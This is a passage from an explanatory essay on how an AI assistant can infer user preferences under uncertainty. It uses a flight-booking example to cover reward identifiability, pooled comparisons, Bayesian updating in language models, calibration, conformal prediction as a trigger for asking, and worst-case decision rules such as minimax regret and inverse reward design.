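When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate the policy with a few extra lines of code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table each add only a few lines to the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account of the user has to specify how large each bias is and when it applies, which takes more code. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the degenerate accounts.

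The claim about realistic accounts is the weakest step. The paper offers it as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. Program length also depends on the programming language. But the paper shows separately that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. This result doesn't require a count of biases or a degenerate planner. In the Boltzmann formula, a user with utilities of 10 for A and 2 for B and β = 0.25 picks A with probability 0.88. A user with utilities of −10 and −2 and β = −0.25 picks A with the same probability, despite preferring B.

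Nobody would take the second account seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann base their reply to their own result on this. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. These can be modest. For instance, requiring β to be positive is enough to exclude the reversed user. The assistant's designer has to supply such assumptions because behaviour alone can't establish them. They are still needed when the assistant asks questions, because "Price matters more to me" is evidence for P only if the assistant assumes that users usually mean what they say.

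### When the model of the user is wrong

A designer's assumptions will never be exactly right, so it matters which errors an assistant can tolerate. Skalse and Abate give necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person's real behaviour can depart from the standard models of choice before the inferred reward is faulty.

In the flight example, if the true β is 0.25 and the assistant assumes 0.5, it will infer a gap of 4 points between A and B instead of 8. It will still rank the flights, and any gambles between them, correctly. The error matters only when the assistant compares the gap with something on another scale, such as the nuisance of being asked a question.

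Assuming the wrong discount factor can reverse the preference an assistant infers. Suppose a user with γ = 0.5 values a good hotel at 6 points. If the hotel comes one step later, it is worth 3 points now. An assistant that assumes γ = 0.9 will infer from the same choices that the hotel is worth 3 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.3 points. If the user can later choose between the hotel and a 5-point upgrade, both available immediately, the assistant will choose the upgrade, and the user will lose a point.

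Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of how a person chooses led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the model improved. They also cite work showing that a mistake about which options the person had can be catastrophic.

People may not have a fixed discount factor. In studies of human choice, hyperbolic discounting often fits better, with a reward t steps away given weight 1 ÷ (1 + kt) for some positive k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1 point, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16 ÷ 2 + 30 ÷ 3 = 1 point at the outset, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth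 −16 + 30 ÷ 2 = −1 point, so they go home without exercising.

The person's preference has changed only because time has passed, and "the best policy" no longer has one obvious meaning. Only exponential discounting, with a fixed γ, never causes such reversals. For other kinds of discounting, the paper concludes that observed behaviour does not generally contain enough information about the reward to identify the right policy. An assistant that infers preferences from gym visits alone can't tell whether to remind the user to go or leave them alone.

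### Pooled comparisons

Developers often train reward models on comparisons made by many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's comparisons but is missing from the model's input. It might be who the person is, what kind of trip they are planning, or which standard they were told to apply.

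The paper proves that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly drawn comparison favours it over another option. Suppose 60% of users are price-minded, 40% are duration-minded, and all compare flights without error using the utilities in the flight table.

| Flight | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda count | Average utility |
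|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | – | 0.5 | 7 |

The learned reward puts A first, although C has the highest average utility. Comparisons record which flight each user prefers but not by how much, so the Borda counts would stay the same even if duration-minded users valued A at −100. The fitted utilities are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. They look like those of one nearly indifferent person, although every user has a firm preference.

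The ranking also depends on which other options are in the data. Adding a flight E that is worth 6 to everyone, and so is worse than C for every user, would move C to the top. A would still win 60% of its comparisons, but C would win 40% against A, 60% against B and 100% against E, an average of 67%.

Users can also exploit the rule. In the three-flight case, if users who prioritize duration falsely say they prefer C to B, C's count rises to 0.7 and C overtakes A, the flight they like least.

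Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model learn a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. A wide distribution indicates that something is missing from the input. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The method detected the conflict without labels for which standard each rater had used.

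### One user and a few turns

Hidden context can also arise within one person's history. Suppose a user is price-minded on holidays, which make up 60% of their trips, and duration-minded on business trips. An assistant that pools their comparisons will always book A, with an average regret of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. Always booking C would give a regret of 3. If the assistant asks whether the trip is for work, it can book the right flight each time.

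No number of bookings under the old timetable could separate K from H, but an assistant can ask about situations those bookings never covered. It could ask whether the user would rather make a connection or miss it and get a free hotel room. If replies follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.25, the user would choose the connection with probability 0.92 under K and 0.08 under H, so one reply choosing the connection would move even odds to about 12 to 1 in favour of K. Asking which ticket the user would buy if passengers made the connection 90% of the time is less informative. The user would choose the connecting ticket with probability 0.78 under K and 0.32 under H, so a reply choosing that ticket would move even odds only to about 2.4 to 1.

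## Estimating how likely each preference is

A posterior gives each hypothesis a weight, which an assistant would lack if it only kept a list of the hypotheses that still fit the evidence. In the flight example, the list is {P, D} at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.99, although a question may well be worth asking at 0.5 and hardly ever is at 0.99.

Suppose p is 0.7 based on the record so far, and the user then buys A while B is also on sale. Assuming that users never err would remove D from the list. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.25, the purchase multiplies the odds on P by 7.4, from 7:3 to about 17:1, and p rises to 0.95. If the user had bought B instead, p would have dropped to 0.24.

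A bare list has the advantage of showing the assistant when its hypotheses are incomplete. Suppose A, B and C are all on sale and the user buys C. Someone who never errs would not buy C under either P or D, so the list is left empty. Under the Boltzmann formula, both hypotheses give C a probability of 0.29, so p stays at 0.7. It would still be 0.7 after three such purchases, even though they have a probability of only 2.5% under either hypothesis. An assistant that relies on a posterior therefore needs to check separately how well its best hypothesis predicts the record.

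### How well language models update

A language model has no explicit table of hypotheses, so it has to do this updating implicitly. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models do this in a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which one a simulated user chose. Each user has one of five attitudes to each feature, from a strong preference for low values to a strong preference for high ones. That makes 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who is indifferent to everything. After each round, the model also makes recommendations for 100 new sets of flights, without being told the answers.

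The benchmark for the models was an ideal Bayesian assistant, which starts by treating all 624 simulated users as equally likely. Because these users never err, each choice rules out every user who would have chosen differently and leaves the rest equally likely. The assistant then recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. It matched the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. It fell short of 100% because five choices often fit several kinds of user.

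| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 33% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B, the best model without special training | 45% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B without special training | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on true answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on the ideal assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

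Without special training, the eight models in the study scored between 37% and 58% after five rounds, and most had barely improved since the first round. Running thirty rounds instead of five made no meaningful difference, and neither did prompting the models to reason step by step. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary for Google Research, explains that such models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

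Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, it recommended the ideal assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Training on the guesses worked better for all three models.

A likely reason is that the ideal assistant's guess depends only on what it has seen so far. Before the first choice, two users with opposite tastes can have the same conversation with an assistant, even though the true answers differ. A model trained on true answers therefore has to fit targets that it couldn't predict from the conversation.

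The training also improved scores on tasks it had not covered. On hotel recommendations, Gemma scored 37% without training, 53% after training on true answers and 66% after training on the guesses. On a shopping task with real product descriptions, it scored 54%, 61% and 73%. Models trained directly on shopping conversations scored higher still.

The researchers also recruited 500 people to act as users. The trained models again improved from round to round, but every assistant, including the ideal one, scored lower than with simulated users because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences. Models without special training did well from the start and then stopped improving. Many people want cheap flights, so a good prior was enough for a good first guess. The trained models did better with people than the ideal assistant, which assumes that every choice reflects the user's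 preferences, so one careless choice can lead it to discard the right hypothesis.

The study's models date from 2024 and 2025, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or those trained to reason at length, would gain as much. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do. The comparison between the two kinds of training is more likely to remain valid, because both were applied to the same models.

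### What the trained models store

A model could copy the ideal assistant's recommendations without storing anything like a belief about the user. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for such beliefs inside the models from the earlier study, mainly the three versions of Gemma. The version trained on guesses agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, the version trained on true answers 69% of the time, and the version without special training at a rate close to chance.

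The two versions also made different errors. When the version trained on guesses got an answer wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the ideal assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice. The version trained on true answers gave them 48% and 26% when it was wrong.

To find stored beliefs, the researchers fitted linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activity. They tested how closely a probe could recover the ideal assistant's beliefs about the user after four choices, measuring the gap by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. A probe that assigned every attitude equal probability would have had a gap of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. The gap was 0.25 in the version trained on guesses and 0.40 in the version trained on true answers. In both versions, the beliefs became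 readable in the middle layers.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's stored beliefs. For each feature, they averaged the model's internal activity over the 500 conversations with the strongest evidence for one preference, such as a preference for low prices. They mixed this average into the model's activity during another conversation and checked whether the recommendation changed when the ideal assistant's would have. Their score gave equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not. The version trained on guesses scored 0.77, and the version trained on true answers scored 0.52, close to chance. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

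Swapping the two versions' beliefs moved both scores to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore helped the version trained on true answers, but did not make it as good as the other had been before the swap.

Another test fed each version's decoded beliefs into an exact calculation of expected utility. Compared with the model's own choices, the calculation raised agreement with the ideal assistant only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the version trained on guesses, but from 0.69 to 0.78 for the version trained on true answers. The version trained on true answers had therefore stored information about the user that it did not fully use.

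A developer could therefore get better recommendations from such a model by asking it to state the user's preferences first. Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate from 1 to 5 how much the user cared about price, for example. Recommendations calculated from those ratings were generally better than the ones the models gave directly.

The evidence for stored beliefs has limits. Changing a single layer at a single word had no effect, so the researchers had to alter eight layers across 33 positions in the text. This showed that the beliefs affect the recommendation, but not how the model combines them with the flights on offer.

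### Calibration and the cost of overconfidence

An assistant is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the stated thing is true. Of all the users to whom it gives p = 0.7, 70% should turn out to be price-minded. The usual measure sorts predictions into bins by stated probability and compares each bin with what happened:

expected calibration error = the sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed share − average stated probability|

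Suppose an assistant assigns 100 users a 0.95 probability of being price-minded, and 70 of them are. It assigns another 100 users a probability of 0.6, and 60 of them are. The prediction is off by 0.25 for the first group and exact for the second, so the expected calibration error is 0.125. An assistant that assigned all 200 users a probability of 0.65 would have an error of zero, since 130 of them are price-minded, but it would not distinguish between users. A low calibration error is useful only if the predictions also vary with the evidence.

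Tsvilodub and colleagues found that both trained versions of Gemma were more decisive than the ideal assistant. On average, the version trained on guesses gave its chosen flight a probability of 0.74 and the version trained on true answers gave 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the ideal assistant. But 0.46 understates how sure the ideal assistant should be, since its recommendations are right 81% of the time. The 0.46 comes from the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and at β = 4 the ideal assistant's probabilities are much closer to the models'.

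A better comparison is with the models' own accuracy in the earlier study, which was 76% after training on guesses and 61% after training on true answers. If those rates hold for the later test, the model trained on guesses was about as confident as it should have been on average, and the model trained on true answers was overconfident by 11 points.

Overconfidence does harm when it stops an assistant from asking. Suppose a question lowers the user's utility by 1 point and always gets a correct reply, so that asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the assistant estimates p at 0.95, it calculates that booking A has an expected utility of 2 + 8 × 0.95 = 9.6, so it commits. If the right probability is 0.7, booking A is worth only 7.6, 1.4 less than asking.

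One mistake about the evidence is enough to cause this. For instance, an assistant that doesn't know the fast flight was sold out will raise p from 0.7 to 0.95 when the user buys the cheap one.

Underconfidence does less harm here than overconfidence. An assistant that puts p at 0.7 when 0.95 is right will ask a needless question, and its user gets 9 instead of 9.6. Errors that don't cross the break-even point, p = 0.875, do no harm because they don't change what the assistant does, so an assistant at 0.6 asks just as it would at 0.7.

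A developer can correct a consistent error by checking past predictions against a record of what users wanted. If only 70% of the users assigned p = 0.95 were price-minded, the assistant can treat 0.95 as 0.7 from then on. But an assistant that always commits at 0.95 learns what users wanted only when they complain or change a booking, so it may need to ask some users anyway.

### Uncertainty in reward models

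The flight assistant has two hypotheses, but a reward model, which is a network that scores a language model's replies, can represent far more. An ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one reply to the other. A probability of 0.5 can mean that the replies are equally good or that the network's training data contained nothing like them.

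An ensemble distinguishes these cases. It consists of several networks, or several small scoring heads on one shared network, trained from different random starting points. The average of their scores is the estimate, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty. If every member scores two replies equally, the replies are probably about equally good. If the members disagree widely, the model lacks evidence. However, members trained on the same data can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

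A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. The network turns a prompt and a reply into a list of numbers z, and the last layer scores the reply as a weighted sum, θ·z. The last layer keeps a bell-shaped distribution around the best-fitting weights, rather than a single set of weights θ, so the score has a standard deviation of √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The matrix H grows with the training comparisons, but only for the features in which the compared replies differed, so a reply with unfamiliar features gets a large standard deviation.

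Either method can put bounds on how likely a preference is. Suppose a model estimates that flight A is worth 10 ± 2 to a price-minded user and flight B is worth 2 ± 2. With β = 0.25, the 8-point gap gives a 0.88 probability that the user prefers A. The smallest plausible gap, 4 points, gives 0.73, and the largest, 12 points, gives 0.95.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, defines a calibration error for these bounds. It sorts the bounds into bins, as before, but counts an error only where the observed share falls outside the bounds. If the bounds are 0.73 and 0.95, there is no error when A wins 80% of such choices, but there is an error of 0.08 when A wins 65%. Bounds of 0 and 1 would never produce an error, so the paper also counts how often a model is both right and confident. A model counts as confident when the two scores' ranges don't overlap.

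The study compared a Bayesian last layer, two kinds of ensemble, and Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to get varied scores. The researchers trained them on three collections of human and AI preferences and tested them on a fourth. The Bayesian last layer performed best in most settings, but an ensemble of small heads beat it on one of the training sets.

The choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Small heads and Bayesian last layers did much better on a network that its developers had already tuned to score replies than on a general-purpose network, where they fell behind methods that also adjust the rest of the network. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

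In the two models whose calibration the paper examines closely, expected calibration error stayed below 0.1 and the error of the bounds stayed below 0.01. An error of 0.1 can still matter when a flight assistant's estimate is near the break-even point of 0.875.

### Labels that hide doubt

The training data can also cause poor calibration. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that a rater who is 51% sure that one reply is better and a rater who is 99% sure produce the same label. This does little harm if a hundred people rate each pair of replies, because the share who choose each reply shows how close the decision was. But if each pair has only one label, a large model can fit the labels best by pushing every probability towards 0 or 1.

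Hahami and colleagues suggest collecting the raters' confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and stating the probability you believe gives the lowest expected score. For someone who believes an outcome has a probability of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 0.95 gives 0.27. The usual training loss also favors stating the probability you believe, so most of the benefit would have to come from adding confidence to the labels.

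The same paper explains what developers assume when they reduce an ensemble to one score. Suppose seven of ten members score flight A at 10 and three score it at 2, while all ten score flight C at 7. Developers who take the average put A ahead, at 7.6, and assume the disagreement is unimportant. Those who take the minimum score A at 2 and put C ahead, which makes sense if the model could be badly wrong.

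A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance, which assumes that the scores form a bell curve, but these scores do not. Their variance is about 15, and subtracting half of it gives A a score of 0.1, lower than any member's score. The variance estimate is also typically off by about 71% in an ensemble of five.

### One user and many users

The number 0.7 can describe one user or a population. A travel company with a million customers may know almost exactly that 70% of them are price-minded, and studying more customers won't change that figure. But the company still doesn't know whether a new customer is price-minded. For that customer, p = 0.7 reflects the company's ignorance, which a few bookings or one reply from the customer could remove.

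An ensemble trained on pooled comparisons can miss this. With enough data, every member will learn the same average score for each flight, and their agreement will look like certainty even though the users disagree. The ensemble's spread measures how well the developer knows that average, so it is little help in estimating what the person making the request prefers, which is part of the hidden context discussed earlier.

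Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, estimate preferences for each user separately. Their reward model scores a reply on several shared styles, such as concise or formal, and gives each user a set of weights on those styles. It represents the user by a bell-shaped distribution, whose centre and spread it calculates from a few of that user's past comparisons. Shared styles help when users' records are short, as in one dataset where users average 5.7 conversations. The method predicted users' choices better than the alternatives on three datasets, including for users not in the training data.

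Lee and colleagues want the uncertainty to cover both scarce data and varied tastes, but in their formula more data always reduces the spread, even for a user whose tastes vary. The formula combines comparisons by adding up their precisions (one divided by the variance), so two comparisons with a variance of 1 each give a combined variance of 0.5, whether they agree or point in opposite directions. The method represents varied tastes separately, as weights divided among several styles.

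The flight assistant should respond to these cases differently. If it has seen only one booking, asking once whether the user cares more about price or time may be enough for years. If the user wants cheap flights on holiday and fast ones for work, further bookings will make the assistant surer of how often the user wants each kind, but not of which kind they want next, so it still has to ask about each trip.

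### Conformal prediction as a trigger for asking

Conformal prediction turns unreliable probabilities into sets of options with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) uses it to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. The paper's method, KnowNo, has a language model propose four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and has the model give each a probability. The robot keeps the options above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose from those left.

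The threshold comes from past cases with known right answers. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means a bad miss. Suppose there are 99 cases and the target is 90%. The method takes the 90th-lowest score, say 0.8, and from then on keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the new case is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than 0.8. In general,

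probability that the set contains the right option ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the error rate that the developer chooses. The cases have to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose an assistant gives A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.05 for every user, when only 70% want A. In about 30 of the 99 past cases, the right flight was B, which gives a score of 0.95. The 90th-lowest score is then 0.95, so the threshold falls to 0.05 and both flights stay in the set. The assistant therefore asks, which is worth 9, compared with 7.6 for committing.

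In one of KnowNo's tests, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, but knew only some of them. The target was for its plans to be right in 75% of trials. They were right in 76%, compared with 41% when the robot never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. In a kitchen task, when the weaker GPT-3.5 replaced the main language model, the plans succeeded just as often, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

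The guarantee is only an average over cases, so 90% coverage overall could mean 95% for the four-fifths of users who are price-minded and 70% for the rest. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026), which applies the method to image search, sets a separate threshold for each type of query. A travel assistant could set separate thresholds for business and leisure trips, but not for P and D, because the user's group is unknown.

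The guarantee also no longer holds if new users or routes differ from those in the past cases. Ren and colleagues note that the robot's success also depends on whether the person gives correct help and whether the robot can carry out the chosen step.

Asking a question can break the guarantee. The assistant chooses its question based on what it already knows, and the reply changes its beliefs, so the situation afterward no longer resembles the past cases. *Show, Don't Ask* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that in image search, coverage fell by up to ten percentage points over successive rounds when the system kept its original threshold. The paper restores coverage by weighting each past case according to how likely the user's replies would have been in that case. This works only as well as the model of how users reply. KnowNo avoids the problem in tasks with several steps by calibrating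 on whole sequences, each scored by its worst step.

An assistant can meet any coverage target by keeping every option and always asking. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduces needless questions by fine-tuning the language model itself. Training adds a penalty whenever the set of options it keeps includes both the right action and another one. In simulated robot tasks, this led to smaller sets and fewer requests for help than ordinary fine-tuning.

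*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee from sets of options to other outputs, including whether a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions. A single parameter controls how cautious the system is, and the method picks the lowest setting that meets the target by a small margin on past conversations. Those conversations must again be exchangeable with new ones.

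None of these rules depends on how bad a mistake would be. With a threshold of 0.2 and p = 0.85, only flight A stays in the set, so the assistant books it. Booking A is worth 8.8 points, slightly less than the 9 from asking. If booking the wrong flight lost the user 80 points instead of 8, the set would still contain only A, and the assistant would still not ask.

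## Giving one answer: the best guess and the compromise

An assistant that gives a single answer must choose it while several preference hypotheses are still open. This is easy if one flight is best under every remaining hypothesis, as with the earlier fourth flight that was as cheap as A and as quick as B. Li and colleagues state the test formally. The assistant lists the actions the user would accept under each complete set of preferences that fits the evidence. If some action is on every list, the assistant should take it. If every list has entries but no action is on all of them, the uncertainty is pivotal.

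The test works without probabilities, because an action on every list is right whether p is 0.5 or 0.99, but it needs a standard for which actions are acceptable. If only the best flight counts, the list is {A} under P and {B} under D, so no flight is on both. If the user would be content with any flight worth at least 7, the lists are {A, C} and {B, C}, so the assistant can book C.

Voting theorists use the same idea when they know only part of each voter's ranking. A necessary winner wins however the voters complete their rankings, and a possible winner wins under at least one completion. Xia and Conitzer (2014) credit Konczak and Lang with these terms in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*. Organisers who collect rankings one question at a time can stop once there is a necessary winner. Checking for one is computationally hard under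 some voting rules when there are many candidates, but an assistant with two hypotheses and three flights only has to compare two columns.

It can be a mistake to discard every option that is not a possible winner, meaning one that is best under at least one hypothesis. Doing so would rule out flight C. Lu and Boutilier give an election as an example in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*. There are five candidates, a to e, and each voter gives a point to each of their top two. Suppose ten voters choose a and b, and ten choose c and b. Another 21 put either a or c first and leave b out of their top two, but the organisers know nothing else about their rankings. Candidate b has 20 points and can't win, because a or c must end up with at least 21. But the organisers risk more by picking a, who could finish 21 points behind c, than by picking b, who can't finish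 more than 11 points behind anyone.

### The expected-utility rule

When no flight passes the shared-action test, the usual rule is to book the one with the highest expected utility. Flight A's expected utility, 2 + 8p, is more than C's 7 when p is above 0.625, and B's, 10 − 8p, is more than 7 when p is below 0.375. Between those values C is best, so under this rule the assistant commits to A or B when it is fairly sure of the user's preference and compromises on C otherwise.

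If p is well calibrated, no other way of choosing a single flight gives users a higher average utility. But the losses are uneven, because duration-minded users get the flight they like least whenever the assistant books A.

### Planning for the worst case

Expected utility is only as reliable as the estimate of p, but other rules need only the list of hypotheses. Maximin, which the University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2* credits to Wald, picks the option with the best worst outcome. The worst outcome is worth 2 for flights A and B and 7 for C, so maximin picks C.

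Minimax regret compares losses instead. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, apply it to a user whose utility function is only partly known:

maximum regret of flight d = the largest value, over all remaining hypotheses, of (utility of the best flight − utility of d)

The assistant books the flight with the smallest maximum regret. This is 8 for A, 8 for B and 3 for C, so the assistant again books C.

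Wang and Boutilier explain the rule as protection against an adversary who chooses the user's utility function after seeing the assistant's decision. A bad prior can do similar harm, even though real users are not adversaries. An assistant that sets p at 0.95 when it should be 0.3 will book A, which is worth 4.4 on average, when C would have been worth 7.

Maximum regret also measures how much the user could still lose. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) point out in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* that an option's maximum regret is zero only if the option is best under every remaining utility function, which is the same condition as the shared-action test. Ruling out more hypotheses can lower the smallest maximum regret among the options but never raise it.

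In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) defends a similar approach to public policy, where the data often fit several theories. Researchers commonly pick the simplest theory and make exact predictions from it. Manski knows of no serious reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true, and argues that planners can make reasonable decisions without accepting any single theory. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies minimax regret to sequences of decisions in which the rewards and transition probabilities may both be uncertain.

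Minimax regret and maximin both pick C here, but they can disagree. Suppose duration-minded users dislike flying so much that every number in their column drops by 6. Flights A, B and C are then worth −4, 4 and 1 to them. Their preferences among the flights and all the regrets stay the same, so minimax regret still picks C. But the worst outcomes are now −4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so maximin picks B.

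### Far-fetched hypotheses

The main objection to worst-case rules is that a very unlikely hypothesis can determine the choice. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the user once had a terrible experience with C's airline, in which case C is worth −90 to them and A and B are worth 5 each. If P and D are otherwise equally likely, C still has an expected utility of 6.9, against about 6 for A and B. But C's worst outcome is −90 and its maximum regret is 95, so both worst-case rules reject it. Someone could invent a similar story about A or B, so the booking would depend on which unlikely hypotheses the designer had thought of.

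The problem is worse when the assistant considers every reward function that fits the user's behaviour. In the earlier example of the tight connection, the old bookings fitted reward functions that gave the connecting ticket any value, however low, under the new timetable. The connecting ticket's worst case therefore has no lower limit, so maximin would always choose the direct ticket, even if 99% of passengers made the connection.

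Worst-case rules also depend on the list of possible preferences including the true one. Viappiani and Boutilier note that regret-based methods don't directly allow for careless answers, so one wrong click can remove the true preference from the list and make the calculated maximum regret too low.

### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply worst-case planning to reward functions written by hand. Designers usually write these with a few familiar situations in mind. Suppose a travel company's designer scores tickets by fare and duration, and tests the score on routes where every ticket is refundable. Taken literally, the score implies that users don't care about refunds. But adding a heavy penalty for non-refundable tickets would have led to the same bookings on those routes, so the designer could equally well have wanted the penalty.

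The paper therefore treats the written reward function, or proxy, as evidence about the true one:

probability of writing a given proxy ∝ exp(β × the true reward that the proxy's behaviour earns, on average, in the training environment)

This is the same Boltzmann formula, except that the designer is choosing a reward function instead of a flight. Applying Bayes' rule gives a posterior over true reward functions. Two candidates that fit the training behaviour equally well and were equally likely beforehand remain equally likely, even if one of them is the proxy itself.

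The robot then samples reward functions from the posterior and looks for the trajectory with the highest worst-case total reward across the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid averaging because maximising the average gives the same plan as treating the mean reward function as certain. At p = 0.7, for example, an assistant that averages would act like one that knew the user valued A at 7.6, B at 4.4 and C at 7.

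"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The proxy rewarded a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off grass. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, but about 5% of each test map was lava, which the proxy did not cover. A robot that followed the proxy as written entered the lava far more often than one that used inverse reward design. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into a known type of terrain. The first robot was then likely to meet some lava that the classifier had mistaken for a target, and the second had more trouble inferring the true reward because it had to work from the classifier's labels.

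The paper's appendix describes how maximin depends on the zero point. If we measure every flight against A, then A is worth 0 under both hypotheses, while B is worth −8 under P and C is worth −3, so A has the best worst case. B and C also win when they are the reference point. A designer therefore has to choose the reference point deliberately. If it is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot will tend to stay where it is. In a preliminary comparison, the best reference point was the robot's average experience in training, perhaps because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

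The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid just as it avoids lava. They expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be needed.

### Balancing the average and the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern has less reason to worry. Even when the stakes are high, pure caution can be absurd, as with a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method maximises a mixture:

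w × expected utility + (1 − w) × conditional value at risk

The designer sets w between 0 and 1. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, here means the average utility in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%.

At p = 0.99, flight A's worst 5% of cases are the 1% in which the user is duration-minded and gets 2, and another 4% in which the user gets 10. These average 8.4, which is better than C's 7, so the method selects A for any w. At p = 0.7, the worst 5% of cases all involve duration-minded users, who get 2. Flight A then scores 7.6w + 2(1 − w), which is more than 7 only if w is above 0.89.

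| Rule | Books A | Books B | Books C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (w = 1) | p above 0.625 | p below 0.375 | In between |
| Average of the worst 5% (w = 0) | p above 0.981 | p below 0.019 | In between |
| Maximin or minimax regret | Never | Never | While P and D both remain possible |

Brown and colleagues tested the method on a simulated problem of when to replace a factory's machine parts. Leaving an old part in place is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. With w = 1, the resulting policy never replaced anything. With w = 0, it always replaced parts in the last of four stages of ageing and sometimes replaced them in the two stages before that. Values in between slightly lowered the average reward but greatly improved the worst cases.

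In another test, a robot saw one demonstration, in which someone stayed on the white squares of a grid. The demonstration didn't show how bad the red squares were, or whether crossing them was worth the time saved. One version of the method scores each policy by how much more reward it earns than the demonstrator did. At w = 0, this version avoided red squares entirely, and as w rose, it became more willing to take shortcuts across them. It did better, on average and in the worst cases, than a purely worst-case method and a method that ignored risk.

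*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), which extends the method, explains that a policy chosen by comparison with the demonstrator can copy the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and improve on the demonstrator where it is not. For example, a travel assistant could keep to the user's usual airport but pick a cheaper fare once it was sure the user cared about price.

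The method only guards against reward functions in the posterior. Brown and colleagues say plainly that it does not guarantee safety.

### The scale problem

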